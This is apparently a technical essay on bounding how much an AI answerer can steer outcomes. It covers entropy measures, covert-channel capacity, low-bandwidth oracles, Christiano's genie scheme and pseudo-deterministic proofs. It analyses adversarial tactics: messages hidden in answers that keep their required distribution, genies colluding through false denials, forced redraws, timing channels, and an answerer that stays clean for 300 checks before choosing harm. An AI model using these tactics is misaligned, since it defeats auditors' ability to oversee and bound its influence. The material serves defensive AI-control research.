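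In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), Mestel proved a general version of this for systems without randomness. A questioner's strategy fixes what they will ask after every possible history. The min-capacity is the logarithm of the largest number of transcripts that any single strategy allows. Neither side can exceed this limit by tossing coins, because a random strategy is equivalent to picking a fixed one at random before the first question.

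### Which measures can be summed

Log-count and Shannon entropy are *subadditive*, meaning the value for several answers together never exceeds the sum of their separate values. Log-count is subadditive because the number of valid pairs is at most the number of possible first answers times the number of possible second answers. The Shannon entropy of a pair is the entropy of the first answer plus the average entropy of the second once the first is known. Knowing the first answer can't raise that average above the second answer's separate entropy, so the total is at most the sum.

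Min-entropy is not subadditive. Suppose the checker accepts only the 1,024 pairs (0, i) and (i, 0), with i from 1 to 512, and the answerer picks one uniformly. Each answer is 0 with probability 1/2, and no other value is as likely, so each answer has a min-entropy of 1 bit. But each pair has probability 1/1,024, so the min-entropy of the pair is 10 bits, which is more than the 2-bit sum for the separate answers.

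| Measure | Each answer | Sum | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-count (bits) | 9.0 | 18.0 | 10 |
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 5.5 | 11 | 10 |
| Min-entropy (bits) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Guessing entropy (guesses) | 129.25 | 258.5 | 512.5 |

An auditor who added the min-entropies would report 2 bits, the min-entropy of an even choice among four pairs. Adding or multiplying guessing entropies can also give the wrong total. A fair coin toss takes 1.5 guesses on average, so the product for two tosses is 2.25, but guessing both results together takes 2.5.

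*Lossless Source Coding with Marginal Distribution Constraint* (Li, Chen and Asoodeh, 2026) considers a series of answers that all have the same distribution but may depend on one another. If the answers are independent, their joint min-entropy is the sum of their separate min-entropies, so the gap between min-entropy and Shannon entropy persists however long the series is. With the right dependence, the joint min-entropy per answer approaches the Shannon entropy of a single answer as the series grows. It can't go higher, because joint min-entropy is at most joint Shannon entropy, which is at most the sum of the separate Shannon entropies. The answerer that gives the usual rota 99% of the time has a min-entropy of only 0.014 bits for a single rota, but over a long series its joint min-entropy could approach 0.18 bits per rota.

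An answerer could use this dependence to send a message. Li and colleagues proved that, for large n, a sender can encode n random bits with no risk of error in about n/H answers, where H is the Shannon entropy of one answer. Every answer still has exactly the required distribution. They suggest, for example, using this to hide a message from an observer who sees only one of the sender's outputs. At 0.18 bits per rota, a 1,000-bit message would take about 5,500 rotas, plus an overhead that is relatively small for long messages. Each rota would still have exactly a 99% probability of being the usual one.

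Min-entropy floors add up if each one holds whatever the earlier answers were. If no answer can have a probability above 2⁻ᵐ given any earlier answers, no series of n answers can have a probability above 2⁻ⁿᵐ. Drawing one of 32 submitted answers for each of ten questions therefore gives a floor of 50 bits if the randomiser makes a fresh draw each time. If it draws once and uses the same position on all ten lists, each answer still has a floor of 5 bits, but the whole series also has a floor of only 5 bits.

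Shannon deficiency is the log-count minus the entropy. On a fixed list with no rule linking the questions, the separate deficiencies add up to at most the total deficiency, because entropy is subadditive. This favours the answerer. Suppose an answerer tosses a fair coin to answer one two-way question and then gives the same answer to a second. Each answer has a deficiency of 0 bits, so an auditor who checks the questions one at a time will find nothing wrong. But the pair has 1 bit of entropy out of a possible 2, so its deficiency is 1 bit, and matching answers are twice as likely as in the lottery.

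### Why no other entropy will do

An auditor might hope to find another measure that is safe to add but less easily fooled by rare answers than Shannon entropy. Aczél, Forte and Ng (1974), in *Why the Shannon and Hartley entropies are ‘natural’*, proved that there is little to choose from. They listed four properties that a measure of expected information should have:

- Adding an outcome of probability zero doesn't change it.
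- It depends on the probabilities but not on which outcome has which.
- Its value for two experiments together is at most the sum of the separate values.
- If the two experiments are independent, it equals that sum.

The only measures with all four properties are linear combinations of Shannon entropy and Hartley entropy (here the max-entropy, H₀). Every Rényi entropy has the first, second and fourth properties, so those of order other than 0 and 1 must lack the third. For each of these orders, some pair of answers has a joint entropy higher than the sum of their separate entropies.

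*Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives a stricter version, in which the joint value equals the sum only for independent experiments. The coefficients of the two entropies then can't be negative.

Li and colleagues showed that much weaker requirements lead to the same result. They kept the rule for independent answers and required that processing an answer never raises its measure. In place of subadditivity, it is enough that either a pair never measures more than twice the larger of its parts, or n answers with the same distribution never measure more than n times one of them. Min-entropy fails both tests on the 1,024 pairs, since 10 bits is more than twice 1 bit. Adding min-entropies is therefore unsafe even when every question has the same min-entropy.

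The first property that Aczél, Forte and Ng list doesn't suit a strategic answerer, which could start giving an answer of probability zero at any time. The auditor should therefore use the log-count instead of H₀.

### Repeated use of a filter

If each answer passes through a noisy filter that makes its random choices independently each time, the auditor can add the min-capacities. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) gives the rules for filters that process different answers and for filters that process the same one.

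With different answers, the min-capacities add exactly. The highest probability of a pair of outputs is the product of the separate highest probabilities, so the sums S multiply. For ten nights with the 10% swap, S is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, and the min-capacity is about 8.5 bits instead of 10. An answerer that wants one particular rota gets it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which is 357 times its probability in the lottery.

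This total is also the limit for an answerer that sees who worked each night before making its next choice. Whatever it has seen, it can't raise the probability of the next output above the highest value in the filter's table, so the probability of a whole series is still at most the product of those values.

If the filters process the same answer, their joint min-capacity is at most the sum of their individual min-capacities. Suppose two witnesses report which doctor the answerer picked, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. One report has a min-capacity of 0.85 bits, and so do both together. When the reports disagree, they cancel out, so someone who starts with no idea which doctor it was still guesses correctly 90% of the time. With a third such witness, going with the majority is right 97.2% of the time, which gives 0.96 bits.

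For a particular prior, however, two reports together can leak more than the sum of what each leaks alone. Kawamoto and colleagues give an example that corresponds to an answerer that picks doctor 1 in 90% of cases. Someone who always guesses doctor 1 is right 90% of the time, and a single report can't improve on this, because even a report that names doctor 0 only makes the two doctors equally likely. But if two reports both name doctor 0, that doctor is nine times as likely as the other, and the overall chance of a correct guess rises to 97.2%. The two reports together therefore leak 0.11 bits, although each leaks 0 bits alone.

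The bound for a general gain function therefore includes a correction. For two filters that process the same input, the correction is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the observer's best expected gain before seeing any output, and the denominator is the smallest positive product of an input's probability and the gain from an action. In the example, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the limit is 3.17 bits, while the actual leakage is 0.11 bits.

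Rare inputs make the correction large, so Kawamoto and colleagues suggest leaving them out of the calculation and adding a small allowance for the error. They tried this on ten uses of a filter whose shared input takes one of its three values only 1% of the time. The true min-entropy leakage is 0.13 bits. Their method gives a limit of 0.74 bits, while adding the min-capacities gives 4.11 bits.

For filters with different inputs, the correction depends on how closely the inputs are related. It disappears if the inputs are independent and the observer's joint gain is the product of the separate gains. The bound also requires that any two input values that can occur separately can occur together. The 1,024 pairs break this condition because 0 is common in each position but never appears in both at once. A strategic answerer can choose such a pattern, so it is safer to use the sum of the min-capacities,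 which requires no assumption about the inputs.

None of these rules holds if the filters share their randomness. Kawamoto and colleagues describe a program that outputs a random bit, then the XOR of that bit and a secret bit. Each output alone is a fair coin toss and reveals nothing, but the two together reveal the secret. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it used one fair coin toss for two nights, swapping the same two doctors on both nights or on neither. The answerer can't influence who works on either night, so each night's min-capacity is 0 bits. But it controls whether the same doctor works both nights, so the joint min-capacity is 1 bit.

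### Logarithmic and linear growth

If every question adds the same number of bits, the total grows in proportion to the number of questions. Mestel proved that for a large class of systems the only alternative is much slower growth. In his model, a deterministic system with finitely many internal states connects two users, Alice and Bob. At each step, both send an input and receive an output. Alice can follow any strategy, and the min-capacity measures how much information about it can reach Bob in n steps.

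This min-capacity grows either in proportion to n or no faster than a multiple of log n. An algorithm can determine which, in time polynomial in the size of the system's description. In the logarithmic case, it also finds the multiple, which is a whole number. If the multiple is zero, the min-capacity never exceeds some fixed number of bits.

When a relay passes Alice's messages to Bob, the amount of choice grows linearly with the number of steps. The relay returns to the same state after every step, so Alice can send a new bit each time, and n steps allow 2ⁿ transcripts, or n bits of choice.

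Mestel's example of logarithmic growth is a scheduler for a shared resource. Bob has priority until Alice asks for the resource. She then holds it for as long as she keeps asking, and once she stops, Bob has priority permanently. If Bob asks at every step, he can see when Alice started and when she stopped, but she has no other way to signal to him. There are about n²/2 ways to choose the two moments in n steps, so the min-capacity is about 2 log₂ n bits.

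| Steps | Relay (bits) | Scheduler (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | About 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | About 39 |

Mestel describes logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous, because logarithmic growth speeds up the search for a secret key by at most a polynomial factor. After a million steps of the scheduler, about 89 bits of a random 128-bit key would still be unknown to Bob. But Alice can leak small secrets quickly. Five steps give her at least ten ways to choose the two moments, enough to tell Bob which of eight blood groups a patient has. Mestel notes that when the number of steps is fixed, the exact count may matter more than the growth rate. A known algorithm computes this count but can be slow for large systems.

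The result also covers systems that make unpredictable choices, if we assume that Alice controls those choices. Mestel left open the cases where the system chooses at random and where a third party who doesn't know Alice's secret makes some of the choices.

An answerer that gets a new question at every step, each with at least two effective answers, is in the same position as Alice with the relay. At 3 bits per question, its total exceeds 1,000 bits at the 334th question.

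## Reducing the choice and checking a claimed bound

To limit the answerer's total choice over many questions, the auditor can ask fewer questions or leave fewer answers open for each one. Leaving fewer answers open also has a drawback, usually that people are more limited in what they can ask or have more to check.

### A short list of permitted answers

Operators can limit an answerer's choice by listing the permitted answers in advance. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies this approach for an *oracle*, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. The paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape its confinement above all else, and has at least one possible answer that would lead to its escape. An unrestricted oracle would give such an answer. A *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose from a list that its operators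 believe contains no such answer. An oracle that can reply only yes or no has 1 bit of choice per question.

Operators who can't vet every entry might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. If the estimate is too high, a dangerous message can still get through. Short answers can also cause harm when people act on them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" can still use the content of its answers to push events in a direction it prefers.

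Splitting a long answer into short ones doesn't necessarily reduce the answerer's choice. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can confirm the first half before they ask for the second. If they can only check the halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and all 1,024 messages are available. A single oracle can do the same if it optimizes its total reward over many questions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require that it optimize only the reward for its current answer.

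A list works best when the correct answer doesn't depend on what the oracle says. In one of their simulations, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have made 6, a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of that forecast would find nothing wrong, even though the forecast had changed the profit.

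*Contest*, a call for good questions to put to such oracles, describes the main drawback, which is that users can't ask whatever they like or have a long discussion to clarify what they mean. Some open-ended questions still fit the format. For example, to find the most promising research project on a list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The random project also gives an auditor a sample from the baseline.

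### One canonical answer

A rule that singles out one valid answer reduces the choice more than a list does. The usual rule accepts only the valid answer that comes first in dictionary order when answers are written as strings. For the ten-night rota, this is the rota that assigns the first-listed doctor to every night. The answerer can then only give that rota or refuse, so it has 1 bit of choice.

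Someone other than the answerer has to fix the rule before the situation is known, because whoever decides which doctor to list first also decides the rota. The canonical answer can still be a bad one. If it is the only harmful rota of the 1,024, the hospital suffers 1,024 times the lottery's average harm, even though nobody steered the choice. An auditor therefore has to examine the canonical answer itself, since its harm can be far from the average over all valid answers.

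Checking that an answer is the first valid one can be much harder than checking that it is valid, because the checker has to rule out every earlier string. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) note in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* that nobody knows an efficient way to do this for the solutions of a general logical formula.

### Random constraints that leave one answer

An auditor who can't check which answer comes first can shrink the set of answers at random. Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, used this idea to investigate whether some search problems are hard because their number of solutions varies widely. They found that the problems stay hard even with at most one solution, so the variation isn't the reason.

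Their method adds the random parity constraints that approximate model counters also use, each of which removes about half of the valid answers. Suppose there are 4,096 valid answers and the auditor adds 13 constraints. Each answer survives with probability 1/8,192, so the expected number of survivors is 1/2. Any two answers both survive with probability 1/8,192², so the expected number of ordered pairs of survivors is just under 1/4. The number of survivors minus the number of ordered pairs is 1 if exactly one answer survives, and zero or negative otherwise. The probability that exactly one answer survives is therefore at least the expected value of this difference, which is at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

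This calculation uses the number of valid answers. *BQP, meet NP* (2024) notes that an approximate count is enough for a constant chance of success. Without one, the auditor must guess how many constraints to add, and the chance of success is roughly proportional to 1/n for n-bit answers. *Algorithmic Aspects of Todas Theorem* (2025) uses 1/(8n), or one in 256 for 32-bit answers.

A much better general method is unlikely. *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, by Dell, Kabanets and colleagues, shows that a success rate above 2/3 would imply that small circuits can solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most complexity theorists doubt that such circuits exist. Ben Daniel's preprint *Constant-Probability Witness Isolation Implies NP ⊆ P/poly* (2026) derives the same consequence from any constant success rate. Daniel's later preprint,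 *Near-Inverse-Linear Barriers for Explicit Affine Witness Isolation* (2026), extends this to rates of 1/n^c with c below 1, such as 1/√n, for methods that add linear equations as Valiant and Vazirani do.

Sometimes no valid answer survives, and the auditor has to draw new constraints. An adversarial answerer can falsely report this to force redraws until a particular answer survives, so the auditor should limit the number of attempts to some T. With 13 constraints each time, any given answer survives at least one attempt with probability at most T/8,192. Multiplying this by the total harm of the 4,096 answers bounds the expected harm at T/2 times the average, or 5 times the average for ten attempts. The bound holds even when several answers survive together, because it adds up the harm from all of them. Any harm from a final refusal must be added to it.

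An honest answerer rarely runs out of attempts. At least one answer survives a given attempt with probability at least 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8, so all ten attempts fail with probability at most (5/8)¹⁰, or 0.9%. But finding an answer that fits the constraints can take the answerer far more work than finding just any valid answer.

### Christiano's yes-or-no queries

Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) proposes a way to extract a canonical proof from a hostile system without letting the system choose the proof. It imagines a very intelligent genie in a bottle that wants to destroy human civilisation but cares even more about being released. A filter checks the genie's message and tells the owner only whether it contained a valid proof of the required form. The filter accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports at the end, so the genie can't signal through timing.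 The owner frees a genie that supplied a proof, destroys one that didn't, and puts each new question to a new genie.

The owner asks for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until a genie succeeds. The owner then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0, or with 1 if that fails, and fixes the remaining bits in the same way. The result is the shortest proof the genies could find, and the first in dictionary order among those of that length.

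This takes about two questions per bit, or two trillion for a proof a trillion bits long. Christiano outlined another version that needs only about 80. A binary search finds the proof's length in about 40 questions, because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. A second search, also about 40 questions, finds how many random constraints leave a single proof, and the filter then lets the last genie's entire proof through. Christiano explained in the comments that this version produces a random proof rather than the first one in order.

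A genie can't get a "yes" without a valid proof. It can withhold a proof it has found, but the owner then destroys the genie. Christiano concluded that a genie that puts its own release first will always supply a proof if it can.

Commenters objected that separate genies might cooperate. Suppose the valid proofs are 0110, 1001 and 1011, and the genies want the owner to receive 1011. The genies asked for a proof beginning with 0 and for one beginning with 100 both stay silent. The owner destroys them, and the remaining questions lead to 1011. By sacrificing only the first of these genies, they could have delivered 1001. The genies can therefore deliver any of the three proofs, which gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of choice, although the scheme was supposed to leave none. In the version with 80 questions, genies can claim that they found no proof meeting the added constraints, which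 can lead the owner to add none. The last genie can then choose any proof of the chosen length.

The genies don't need to communicate, because similar systems in similar positions may be able to predict one another. One commenter suggested that they could all aim for the first proof in dictionary order that contains a harmful message. Another suggested that they might commit to cooperating before any of them knows whether it will be destroyed. Christiano first replied that a genie gains nothing from the others' cooperation once it has lost its own release. He later conceded that nobody could prove a rational agent would behave as he assumed, and added that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

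Christiano's scheme relied on what each genie wants and didn't limit what the genies could do together. An auditor can get the correct figure by counting every transcript they could produce, including those with false denials, without working out what rational genies would do.

### Making the answerer prove that it had no choice

In Christiano's scheme, a "yes" comes with a proof but a "no" doesn't. *Pseudo-deterministic proofs*, introduced by Goldwasser and colleagues, cover both answers. Each question has one canonical answer, and the answerer exchanges messages with a checker that makes its own random choices. An honest answerer can get the canonical answer accepted with probability at least 2/3. Whatever a dishonest one does, there is at least a 2/3 probability that the checker either outputs the canonical answer or rejects. Repetition can make the remaining probability of error very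 small, but an auditor should add it to the probability of harm.

One of their examples is matching two networks, which means relabelling the points of one so that its links coincide with those of the other. Two rings of ten points match in 20 ways, because one ring can be turned to ten positions and flipped over in each. To prove that a match is the first in dictionary order, the answerer rules out any earlier match by showing that certain modified versions of the networks don't match.

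The checker can test a claim that two networks differ by more than their labels by secretly picking one, shuffling its labels and asking the answerer which one it was. An answerer with enough computing power can always tell if the claim is true. If it is false, the shuffled copies look the same and the answerer can only guess, so a false claim has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

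The method probably doesn't extend to every problem with checkable solutions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if it worked in a fixed number of rounds for even one NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP), the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. This is a series of increasingly difficult classes of problems, and most researchers believe it doesn't collapse. Given many rounds, an answerer with enormous computing power can still prove that its solution comes first.

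For easier problems, the extra checking can take little computation. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) gives a method for linear programming, which finds the best values for a set of variables under linear constraints. Several solutions may be equally good, so the method treats the last one in dictionary order as canonical. With d variables and constraints, the checker needs about d² steps, while the fastest known way to find a solution takes about d^2.37. For d = 10,000, that is roughly 100 million steps compared with 3 billion, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

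Goemans and colleagues also describe a use in cryptography. A central authority that publishes the numbers on which everyone's encryption depends could pick numbers for which it knows a secret way to break the encryption. If it proves that the numbers are canonical, users know that it had no choice, provided that it didn't also choose the rule that makes them canonical.

### A schedule from start to finish

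A clinic has six patients to scan tomorrow. An answerer assigns each to the morning or the afternoon and to one of two identical scanners. The checker accepts every combination, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 valid schedules. The time of day affects the patients but the scanner doesn't, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 distinct effects, each shared by 64 schedules.

The scanner column could still carry a six-bit message to anyone who sees it, so the clinic deletes the column and assigns the scanners by coin toss. It also publishes the schedule at five o'clock, no matter when the answerer delivers it. If the answerer refuses, the clinic sends all six patients to another hospital. There are then 65 possible outcomes, so the log-count is log₂ 65, or about 6.02 bits.

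Harm is the probability of a serious accident, and the baseline gives each of the 65 outcomes an equal chance. Suppose the average harm under this baseline is 1 in 100,000. The counting bound then limits the harm of the worst outcome to 65 in 100,000, or 0.065%. This holds whatever the answerer knows about the patients, but any error in the average carries over to the bound. The clinic would need about 300,000 accident-free draws to establish an average this low by trial alone, so it would probably have to rely on records of similar scans.

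To tighten the bound, the clinic can require eight schedules with different times and draw one at random. Steering can then multiply the schedules' average harm by at most 64/8 = 8. But the answerer can still refuse, and the overall average doesn't show how harmful refusal is. All the harm might come from sending patients to the other hospital, in which case an answerer that refuses still causes 65 in 100,000.

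The clinic therefore has to assess refusal separately. If it finds a harm of 1 in 100,000, the 64 effects also average 1 in 100,000, and the draw limits their expected harm to 8 in 100,000. The table also includes random constraints on the six times of day, with seven constraints per attempt and at most ten attempts.

| Arrangement | Upper bound on harm (per 100,000) |
|---|---|
| One schedule, effects and refusal counted | 65 |
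| Draw from 8, harm of refusal unknown | 65 |
| Draw from 8, refusal has a harm of 1 and must come before the draw | 8 |
| Draw from 8, refusal has a harm of 1 and may come after the draw | 9 |
| Random constraints, refusal has a harm of 1 | 6 |

Requiring a canonical schedule, such as everyone in the morning, would leave only two answers to assess, that schedule and a refusal. But the clinic could then write the schedule itself, and it would lose any benefit it hoped to get from the answerer's judgement.

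These figures are for a single day. Over 250 days, if each day's average stays the same, the clinic should expect at most 0.16 accidents without the draw. An accomplice who sees every schedule could receive up to about 1,506 bits over the same period.

### Signs of a bad claim

Anyone checking a claimed bound should first look for the baseline. A factor of 65 does not determine the risk by itself, so the claim should state the baseline distribution, its average harm and the evidence for that average.

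Missing outcomes are harder to spot. A claim of exactly 6 bits for the clinic would leave out refusal. Including it adds only 0.02 bits, but refusal may be the most harmful outcome. Timing can increase the count more. If the clinic published each schedule on arrival and the answerer could send it at any minute of an hour, the log-count would rise to 11.9 bits.

Counting answers by their wording can make a bound too high or too low. If the clinic treated all 4,096 schedules and refusal as separate outcomes with the same average harm, its bound would rise from 0.065% to 4.1%. With a min-entropy floor, the same mistake favours the answerer. An answerer that always picks the same times but chooses the scanners at random has a min-entropy of 6 bits if the auditor compares whole schedules. This equals the 6-bit log-count of the effects, so the answerer would appear to choose the times by a perfect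 lottery.

A claim may also rest on an entropy or a fault rate estimated from past behaviour. Suppose the clinic has checked 300 schedules and found no faults. If faults occurred independently on 1% of days, the chance of 300 clean schedules would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of random faults is below about 1%. But an answerer that waits until day 301 to choose the worst schedule would always produce 300 clean ones first. For that answerer, the bound is still 65 in 100,000.

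An auditor learns more from sampling if the answerer can't know which answers will be checked. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends choosing them at random after the answerer has given them all. If 100 of 10,000 answers are bad, a random check of 300 misses all of them only about 5% of the time, even if the answerer placed them deliberately. If only one is bad, the check misses it 97% of the time. The result of the check applies only to those 10,000 answers.
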